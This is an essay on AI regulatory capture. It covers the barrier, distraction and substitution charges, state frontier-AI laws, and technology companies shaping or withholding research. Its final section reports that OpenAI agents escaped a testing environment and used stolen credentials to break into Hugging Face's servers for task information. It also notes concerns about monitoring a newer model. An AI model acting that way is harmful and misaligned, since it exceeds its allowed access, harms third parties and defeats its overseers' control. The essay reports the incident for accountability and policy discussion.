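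Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Some American states made liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. The two groups didn't have to conspire, and the Baptists could be sincere.

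A safety rule can protect large firms because much of the cost of obeying it is fixed. Suppose compliance costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.1% for one that earns $5 billion. If the law exempts companies earning less than $500 million, the small company pays nothing, and companies just above the threshold bear the heaviest burden, which is only 1% of their revenue. Any test of the charge should therefore start with which companies the rule exempts.

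### Who made the charge

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI was dangerous, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. He added that people paid to spread alarm were probably bootleggers too.

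That September, Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, gave a talk on regulatory capture at a conference run by the *All-In* podcast. He described cases from telecommunications and medical software, then warned that AI companies were asking for regulation unusually early. In October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture regulation of the industry through corporate lobbying. Hassabis said he disagreed.

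All four accusers had a financial interest in open models or start-ups, which strict rules might have harmed. They were no more disinterested than the people they accused, though this doesn't refute their charge.

The most consequential version of this charge came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in Lee 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied in a public statement that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted businesses with revenue under $500 million, and said the company would prefer a national standard.

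Amodei's point about customers is weaker than it looks. Anthropic sells to start-ups that build products using its models, but start-ups that train their own advanced models compete with it. A company could want many customers and few competitors. His point about the exemption is stronger because anyone can check it.

### Three different charges

People use "regulatory capture" for at least three claims about AI safety, and evidence against one may not affect the others.

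| Charge | What it says | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Leading companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford | They back rules that reach small firms, resist exemptions and support licensing, while start-ups object |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms | People who hear about extinction care less about present harms, and lawmakers neglect them |
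| Substitution | Companies use safety techniques to escape or replace binding law | Companies cite their voluntary practices as a reason for exemptions or delay, and any law that passes asks for little more than they already do |

Andreessen, Gurley, Ng, LeCun and Sacks mainly made the barrier charge. The distraction charge is more common among critics who want stronger regulation of discrimination, surveillance and similar harms. The two charges can conflict, because a company that wanted a legal barrier would need lawmakers to pass a law, while a company that wanted to distract lawmakers might be satisfied if they passed none.

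### Who the laws exempted

The table lists the main laws and proposals except California's vetoed SB 1047. It includes Illinois's SB 315 because it has the strictest audit requirement of the state laws.

| Measure | What it required | Who was exempt | Who backed and fought it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (2024) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; testing and incident reports for the most capable models | Open models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk; no general exemption for small firms | Parliament's negotiators for; France, Germany and Italy sought self-regulation, and the French start-up Mistral lobbied against strict rules | Applied from August 2025; the Commission proposed softening other parts of the Act that November |
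| California SB 53 (2025) | A published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer; firms with revenue of $500 million or less escaped the heaviest duties | Anthropic and safety groups for; the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress against | Signed in September 2025, without the outside audits in an earlier draft |
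| New York RAISE Act (2025) | A safety protocol and incident reports within 72 hours | After amendment, much the same firms as in California | Safety groups for; much of the industry against | Signed in December 2025, without mandatory audits, then amended to resemble SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | A published framework and yearly independent audits | Firms with revenue of $500 million or less from the main duties | Anthropic and OpenAI for; NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and other trade groups against | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
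| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | States to stop enforcing most AI laws for ten years | None needed, since it removed duties | Senator Ted Cruz, investors and business groups for; Anthropic and many state officials against | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to one |
| Executive order of December 2025 | The Justice Department to challenge state AI laws; some broadband money withheld from states with "onerous" ones | None needed | Sacks and other supporters of preemption for; privacy groups and state lawmakers against | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
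| FRONTIER Act (proposed July 2026) | Transparency, audits and emergency powers over dangerous models | Duties rise with revenue and spending on AI | Sponsors from both parties; the trade group TechNet welcomed it without endorsing it | Not passed, and its preemption clause is being rewritten |

The American safety laws do not fit well with the charge that safety rules are meant to shut out smaller competitors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the California, Illinois and amended New York laws have very similar definitions and thresholds. Their main duties therefore fall on a few very large developers, including the ones accused of wanting protection. A company that trains a smaller model has no duties under these laws.

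The lobbying doesn't fit the charge well either. If safety laws were a barrier to entry, we would expect the leading companies to support them and start-ups to object. In Illinois, two companies that would have to pay for audits did support the bill, but its opponents included Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which Amazon and Google both support. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that their main argument was that the audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet made a similar objection, according to the Springfield Business Journal. These objections are about whether the rule would work and may be sincere, but they came from groups that represent some of the largest technology companies.

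The attempts to block state laws also help test this charge. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* promoted the 2025 moratorium as a way to protect small firms from conflicting rules, and many start-up founders probably wanted it. But the committee's later *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*, which backed a broader plan for light regulation, includes Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce as well as Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups. Large companies that wanted state laws as a barrier against start-ups would not have joined the start-ups' investors in asking for fewer rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, however.

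The Obsolete Newsletter tested the charge another way, by collecting what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said, as of late 2024, about AI causing human extinction. If fear of AI helped large companies, their leaders should have spread it. Among the current leaders, only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. This is good evidence against an industry-wide campaign of alarm. It is less relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, the main targets of the charge, whose leaders did warn of extinction.

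### Where the barrier charge does better

The best evidence for the barrier charge is the federal licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023. Licensing is a classic way to keep out competitors, and OpenAI had the leading product at the time. Altman said that start-ups and open-source models below a capability threshold should be left alone, but the threshold would have mattered a great deal to anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI.

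The company's later conduct is hard to reconcile with a plan to build that barrier. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU to weaken the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies release models would be disastrous. OpenAI had far more money and influence by then, so if it had wanted licences as protection, it would have been better placed to get them. A reader commenting on the Obsolete Newsletter's article suggested instead that Altman exaggerated the risk to attract money and support, then played it down once safety became costly. That would be opportunism rather than the barrier strategy, and it ends in threat deflation.

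The European rules also fit the charge better than the American ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU sets a lower computing threshold for its strictest duties and that its regulators can designate smaller models directly. Mistral, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Google, had reason to fear the cost of complying. It later signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The largest company to refuse was Meta, one of the supposed beneficiaries of strict rules.

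Thresholds can also become stricter over time. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a fixed threshold set at the level of today's most advanced models will eventually cover ordinary ones, including those of firms too small to comply. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on computing power alone. A revenue threshold largely avoids it, because cheaper computing doesn't by itself raise a company's revenue.

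The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious safety incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an outside organisation to assess their risks continuously. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1.5% of the annual AI spending of a company just above the $1 billion threshold. That cost is unlikely to determine who can build an advanced model.

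### What became of federal preemption

Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override state AI laws without such a law. After the December 2025 order, the White House released a framework in March asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC disputes the agency's authority to override state laws.

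Colorado backed down before any court ruled on its 2024 law, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

Even a voluntary federal measure met resistance. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order that would let companies show new models to the government before release. Lee reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days for this and imposed no penalties, and that Sacks had objected by phone. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also mentions reported calls from other technology leaders. The version signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order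 creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). This looks like industry influence on policy, but by people who wanted less oversight.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says the bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while placing duties on the leading developers. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one that addressed catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, would preempt less state law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident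 reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the distraction charge in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. Cigarette makers cast doubt on present harms, but he argues that AI executives point to enormous future harms so that present ones look small. He notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement that AI executives had signed. She praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech and later,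 he says, pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

The events happened in that order, but the order doesn't establish the cause. ChatGPT appeared between the earlier documents and the speech, and it changed the views of many people, including researchers with no company to protect. The AI Act became law after the speech, with its rules on discrimination and other present harms intact. The Commission's main proposal to soften the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

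Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, describes a plan to delay the rules for high-risk systems by about a year, until late 2027 or 2028. These rules cover uses such as hiring, so they deal with present harms. She attributes this softening to the belief that regulation obstructs innovation, the idea of a race with the United States and China, and companies' control of technical knowledge. The private bodies writing the necessary standards had also missed their deadline. She believes industry captured the process, but fear of extinction plays little part in her account.

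Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried people were about different risks.

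The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which had worried them much more to begin with. This is strong evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes the public forget discrimination or misinformation.

The experiments can't show whether years of such headlines would have the same result. They also measured worry, which people can feel about several things at once. But legislators have limited hearings, staff and days in session, so one subject can displace another on their agenda even if they care about both. State legislation shows little sign of this, since many of the AI measures adopted in 2025 dealt with present problems such as deepfakes.

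AlgorithmWatch's more careful argument is about priorities and money rather than public opinion. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should dominate decisions made now. If a calculation counts every person who might ever live, even a 1% risk of extinction outweighs any present harm. They also point out that warnings about a distant catastrophe cost companies little in the near term. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't rule out this influence on priorities, because donors and officials could accept the calculation even if the public never did. But most of the laws in the table don't depend on it. They define a catastrophe as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which would matter to people alive today.

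The behaviour of Musk's company xAI fits the distraction charge quite well. Musk has warned about extinction for over a decade. xAI signed the EU code's chapter on safety and security but not its chapters on transparency and copyright, and it sued Colorado over a law about discrimination. A company could act this way because it sincerely thought only catastrophic risks justified regulation. It would also act this way if it found that rules about catastrophe cost it little and rules about its present business cost it a lot.

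### Safety techniques in place of law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine the techniques themselves. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing software in the early 2000s exploited gaps in copyright law. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law, by placing its conduct outside the law's definitions or making that conduct harder to detect. Or it can use technology to influence future law.

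Encryption, training on data that stays on users' devices, and synthetic data all protect privacy to some extent. Yew and Judge argue that these techniques can also help a company claim that data protection law no longer applies to what it is doing. Google told EU officials drafting the AI Act that such techniques deserved priority, and that using them would make some of the proposed data requirements difficult to meet. These protections would then reduce regulators' access to the data.

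Safety tests and open releases of models are among the techniques that influence future law. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. Amodei used the same word in 2024 when he argued against overly prescriptive AI legislation in California. If the tests are too immature for legislation but mature enough for a company's own policy, the company keeps control of both the test and the decision. Open releases can serve the same purpose for companies that publish their models, which have sought exemptions by arguing that openness is good for research.

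Yew and Judge say that the techniques may still work as advertised. Encryption that lets a company avoid a subpoena also keeps out thieves. Their argument is about a technique's other effects, so it doesn't depend on the company being insincere. For the same reason, a legal advantage is weak evidence of motive. A better test is whether a company resists when lawmakers try to make its voluntary practice compulsory.

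On that test, the record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported compulsory audits in Illinois. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI and Google opposed a Massachusetts proposal in 2026 that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic supported it. Anthropic also opposed an Illinois bill, supported by OpenAI, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm in return for published safety reports. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* quotes Anthropic's lobbyist calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill is close to what Yew and Judge describe, since a safety practice would replace a legal duty.

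### Laws that resemble company policy

The laws' content supports the substitution charge better than the lobbying does. CSIS compared state bills with EU rules and the industry's own commitments, and found that modest state laws that mirror industry practice had passed, while the heaviest proposals had failed. Nearly all the frameworks call for developers to write and publish a safety plan and to assess and reduce risks, which leading companies had already promised to do. The newer bills omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

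Even the Illinois audit will check only whether a company followed its own published framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. The NYU centre supports the law but warns that some companies' commitments are too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts.

The resemblance could be innocent, because lawmakers often begin with good existing practice that they know is feasible. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw convergence between states as a possible basis for a broader national standard. But legislators in California and New York removed the audits, which were the parts that would have made companies do more. The NYU centre attributes the removal in New York to months of negotiation in which industry had strong influence, and CSIS describes fierce opposition. If this is capture, it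 produced weak rules instead of barriers to competition.

Policy experts expect capture of this kind. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how industry might capture American policy on general-purpose AI. Unlike Andreessen, the experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

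Wei and colleagues also recorded how the experts thought companies exert influence.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how well it works. Seventeen people can't represent the field, and experts who worry about AI companies may be more willing to discuss capture. But agenda-setting is still a useful idea here because it doesn't require lies or bribes. A company that persuades lawmakers to start from its own safety framework has already decided which questions they will discuss.

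### A sincere company can still shape the rules

The strongest version of the charge assumes that the warnings are honest. A company can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and also prefer the precautions that suit it. If Anthropic already pays for extensive safety tests, a law requiring them costs it less than it costs a rival that has skipped them. Anthropic then has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to support the same bill. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said that it would prefer federal rules, but that progress in AI would not wait for agreement in Washington. A company worried about AI risk would say this, and so would a company with low compliance costs.

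Terms.Law (2026) describes two company strategies for state AI laws. Anthropic backs bills that each go further than the last, while OpenAI wants states to adopt one common standard. Anthropic's approach would hurt rivals with weaker safety programmes, and OpenAI's would limit how demanding the rules become. Both are also reasonable ways to regulate a new technology. Lawmakers have nobody else with enough technical knowledge to tell them what is missing from these proposals, and that endangers the public more than either company's motives do.

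An industry can also capture a regulator long after it is created. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railroads, which had angered many farmers and merchants. In 1935 Congress gave the commission power over trucking too, and for decades the commission limited the entry of new trucking firms that might have competed on price. The original complaints about the railroads were genuine, but public anger faded while the companies continued to care about every decision.

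An AI regulator could follow the same course. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department would license the organisations that check the largest developers, and each developer would hire its own checker. A checker that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. Perhaps for this reason, the bill would require a yearly report to Congress on whether the checkers remain independent of the industry. Ball would authorise several competing private bodies instead of one central regulator, but developers could then choose the most lenient, a risk he also tries to guard against.

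None of this shows that the original danger was exaggerated. Dickinson uses the threat of capture to argue that courts should mostly apply existing general laws to AI, because large technology companies will shape any AI-specific ones. That is a reason to be cautious about how regulation is designed, and it would apply equally if AI were as dangerous as the most pessimistic safety advocate believes.

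### A charge that fits every outcome

Critics often stand by an accusation of capture whatever the accused company does. If it supports a rule, they say the rule must protect it, and if it opposes the rule, they say the industry is buying its freedom from oversight. Supporters of regulation also argue this way. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* said Big Tech was "celebrating" the June 2026 draft, although the draft would also have imposed federal duties on the leading developers. A bill's popularity with companies is relevant, but it can't show by itself whether the bill is bad.

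Suppose a sincere company and a self-serving one would each support SB 53 70% of the time. A company's support would then be no evidence of which kind it is. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a self-serving company, seeking a barrier to competitors, would lobby to lower the revenue threshold half the time, and a sincere one would do so a tenth of the time. Finding such lobbying would multiply the odds of self-interest by five, and finding that a company had not done it would cut those odds by almost half. These percentages are invented, but the published evidence contains no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI tried to bring start-ups under the state laws.

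The most useful evidence would be the amendments each company requested, especially in private. Requests to lower a threshold, forbid open models or require a licence that only a few firms could obtain would support the charge that companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, while requests to remove audits or shield developers from lawsuits would suggest ordinary resistance to regulation. In its public requests on SB 1047, Anthropic asked for the removal of most of the state's power to sue before harm occurred, which would have helped its competitors as much as itself.

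## Looking for evidence that companies withhold or shape

The most damaging evidence against the tobacco companies was their own internal documents, which let a judge compare what executives told the public with what their scientists had told them. Researchers later compared Exxon's internal climate projections with its public statements. A similar case against an AI company would need an internal finding, a public statement that contradicts it, and dates showing that the speaker could have known about the finding. All three are needed because any competent company studies the faults of its products, and someone who gives a false reassurance may simply be wrong.

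A company can also keep the public ignorant without contradicting itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe technology companies hiding internal research, publishing selectively, designing studies that are unlikely to find harm, funding academics whose views suit them and blocking outsiders' access to data. Few of these practices are fraudulent or illegal. Most of the examples come from social media, which researchers have studied for longer than chatbots. The examples are therefore better evidence of how technology companies treat unwelcome research than of what anyone knows about advanced AI.

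### Research that stays inside the company

To run its service, a social network records what its users see and do, so its staff may discover harm during ordinary work. But the researchers who analyse those records usually work under non-disclosure agreements and need the company's permission to publish.

Meta faces the most detailed allegations. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. Four other Meta staff later gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual reality headsets. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the four said Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm. They also said Meta's lawyers had told researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets, because it might cause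 trouble with regulators.

Meta said that any such deletions would have been made to protect the privacy of minors. That would justify removing a child's name or voice from a report, but not the report's conclusion. Determining what, if anything, Meta removed would require both the original and edited versions. The alleged legal advice is harder to investigate because there is no data to leak if a company never collects it.

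In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for endangering children and awarded $375 million. Digital Journal's *Meta ordered to pay US state $567 mn to abate 'public nuisance'* (2026) reports a further order in August. That month, a federal jury in California heard claims by several states that Meta had hidden the harms of social media. Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told* reports a whistleblower's testimony that Mark Zuckerberg ignored calls to put children's safety first while publicly praising Meta's safety practices. This testimony is an allegation, and a company can endanger children without withholding research. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, as they did with tobacco companies.

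Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru was about AI itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google said that she had resigned and that the paper did not meet its standards. The dispute didn't keep the findings from the public, because the paper was published anyway and became one of the best-known criticisms of large language models. Other employees may still have concluded that they could lose their jobs over such work.

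### Publication limits at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers could hold a paper back for up to six months and barred some papers altogether. According to a personal blog's summary of the newspaper's report (joshuaberkowitz.us), DeepMind said that the new process saved wasted effort by telling researchers early on which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

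Commercial rivalry explains most of this. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and other companies used it to build products that now compete with Google's. Keeping the next such method secret wouldn't hide a danger from anyone. But the scientists also said DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Weaknesses in widely used models are part of the evidence on AI risk, so a company can cause threat deflation while trying only to protect its market position. None of these accounts describes DeepMind suppressing a finding that one of its models was dangerous.

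The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a *Wired* investigation. Anonymous sources told *Wired* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on job losses and preferred favourable findings, such as an estimate that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day. At least one other member of his team had also left.

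OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution and had to take responsibility for outcomes. This is compatible with much of what Cunningham said, because Kwon accepted that the company's position affects how it handles research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing political crises. This arrangement lets people responsible for the company's reputation influence its research, as lawyers did at the tobacco companies' research committee. It doesn't show that they used that power, and nobody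 has yet produced a completed study that OpenAI refused to release.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, wrote under his own name that the company had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its work, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". His complaint was about caution in general, which could hold back reassuring papers as well as alarming ones.

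### How a published study can miss harm

Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that all of this may be true, but the list of Facebook's effects is incomplete. They also discuss a paper by Facebook employees that reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. Facebook had acted during a surge of hate speech in 2020 that later subsided on all platforms, so the fall might have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook reports a failed attempt. The company has presumably had some failures after so many years of dealing with hate speech, but outsiders can't tell how many.

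The choice of statistical standard can matter as much as the choice of what to publish. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below 0.05. The more outcomes they test, the more likely a false positive becomes. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. Researchers who test many outcomes therefore often adjust their p-values upward.

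Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's researchers and their academic partners used different standards in different studies. One effect measured in those studies was a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people stopped using the platform during the 2020 election. The p-value was 0.015 before adjustment and 0.076 after.

| Standard for significance | What Meta's researchers used it for | Does the Trump result meet it? |
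|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Benefits to well-being | Yes, even after adjustment |
| Below 0.05 | Benefits to voter turnout | Yes, before adjustment |
| Below 0.05 after adjusting for the number of tests | Possible harms in the 2020 election | No |

The election project's two academic leads already had ties to Meta, and they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project. The strict standard was still good practice for a study with many outcomes, and different teams ran the two studies, so the difference in standards could have arisen without anyone planning it. But a reader who saw only the conclusions would learn that Facebook raises turnout and has no significant effect on how people vote, but not that the second result was tested against a stricter standard than the first. A fair comparison of a company's studies of benefit and harm requires checking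 their thresholds and applying the same one to both.

Meta also took 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content while the election research was under way, and did not disclose them when the first papers appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters on a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. Meta had an obvious public reason to act against harmful content around an election, but the reviewers needed to know that the platform was not operating as usual during the study.

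Companies make similar choices when they test AI models, about how long to test, how hard testers try to provoke bad behaviour and which version of the model they use. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. A short test can be honest and still find less than a long one. A statement that testers "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability therefore means little without the number of attempts and the time spent.

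### Academics' dependence on company money and computers

Independent academics could check the companies' findings, but many of them depend on the same companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They likened NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to an imaginary large health policy conference on tobacco at which tobacco companies had funded many of the speakers and much of the event. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one.

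The comparison shows an opportunity for influence but doesn't measure the influence itself. Barnes and Bero compared the conclusions that authors with and without industry ties reached in reviews of passive smoking, while Abdalla and Abdalla counted only the ties. A former Google intern and a professor whose whole laboratory is funded by Google both have a tie, but they have very different reasons to worry about offending the company.

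Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the wider shift toward industry in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023). About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and the share of papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the broader category of "notable" models and found that industry produced nearly 90% of them in 2024.

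The figures for models matter most. Universities still write many papers, but few can afford to train the kind of model that causes concern, so their researchers study company products on terms the companies set. This dependence may matter more than industry funding. A researcher who refuses all industry grants still needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model or see how it was trained.

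Readers often can't tell who has industry funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company as a funder. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. Better evidence is that some authors disclosed industry funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute this to loose habits in the field rather than deliberate concealment. Many academics who study catastrophic risk take money from safety donors, and they should disclose it too, so that readers can tell who funds them.

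Companies have also withdrawn access they used to give. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what spread on Facebook. X told some academics to delete the data they had gathered or pay $42,000 a month. Facebook demanded that a New York University project stop collecting data on political advertisements, and later disabled the researchers' accounts. X sued a group that had reported a rise in hate speech after Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. Companies usually defend such restrictions as protecting users' privacy. That argument has some merit after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Facebook placed fewer restrictions on the data it gave private companies than on the data it gave researchers.

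A company can also share a lot of data but leave out what researchers need to study harm. In a current project on teenagers' well-being, Meta is giving data to four outside laboratories but won't let them request the content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Without access to the content, the outside laboratories can't test whether that material does harm.

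### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). About a month later OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

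OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the researchers' responses. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting. She says she later asked the IT department to remove that access, but it had not done so. Balesni believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

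In a joint letter, the three denied being the source of a leak to *The Information*, a technology news site, about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model. They wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see.

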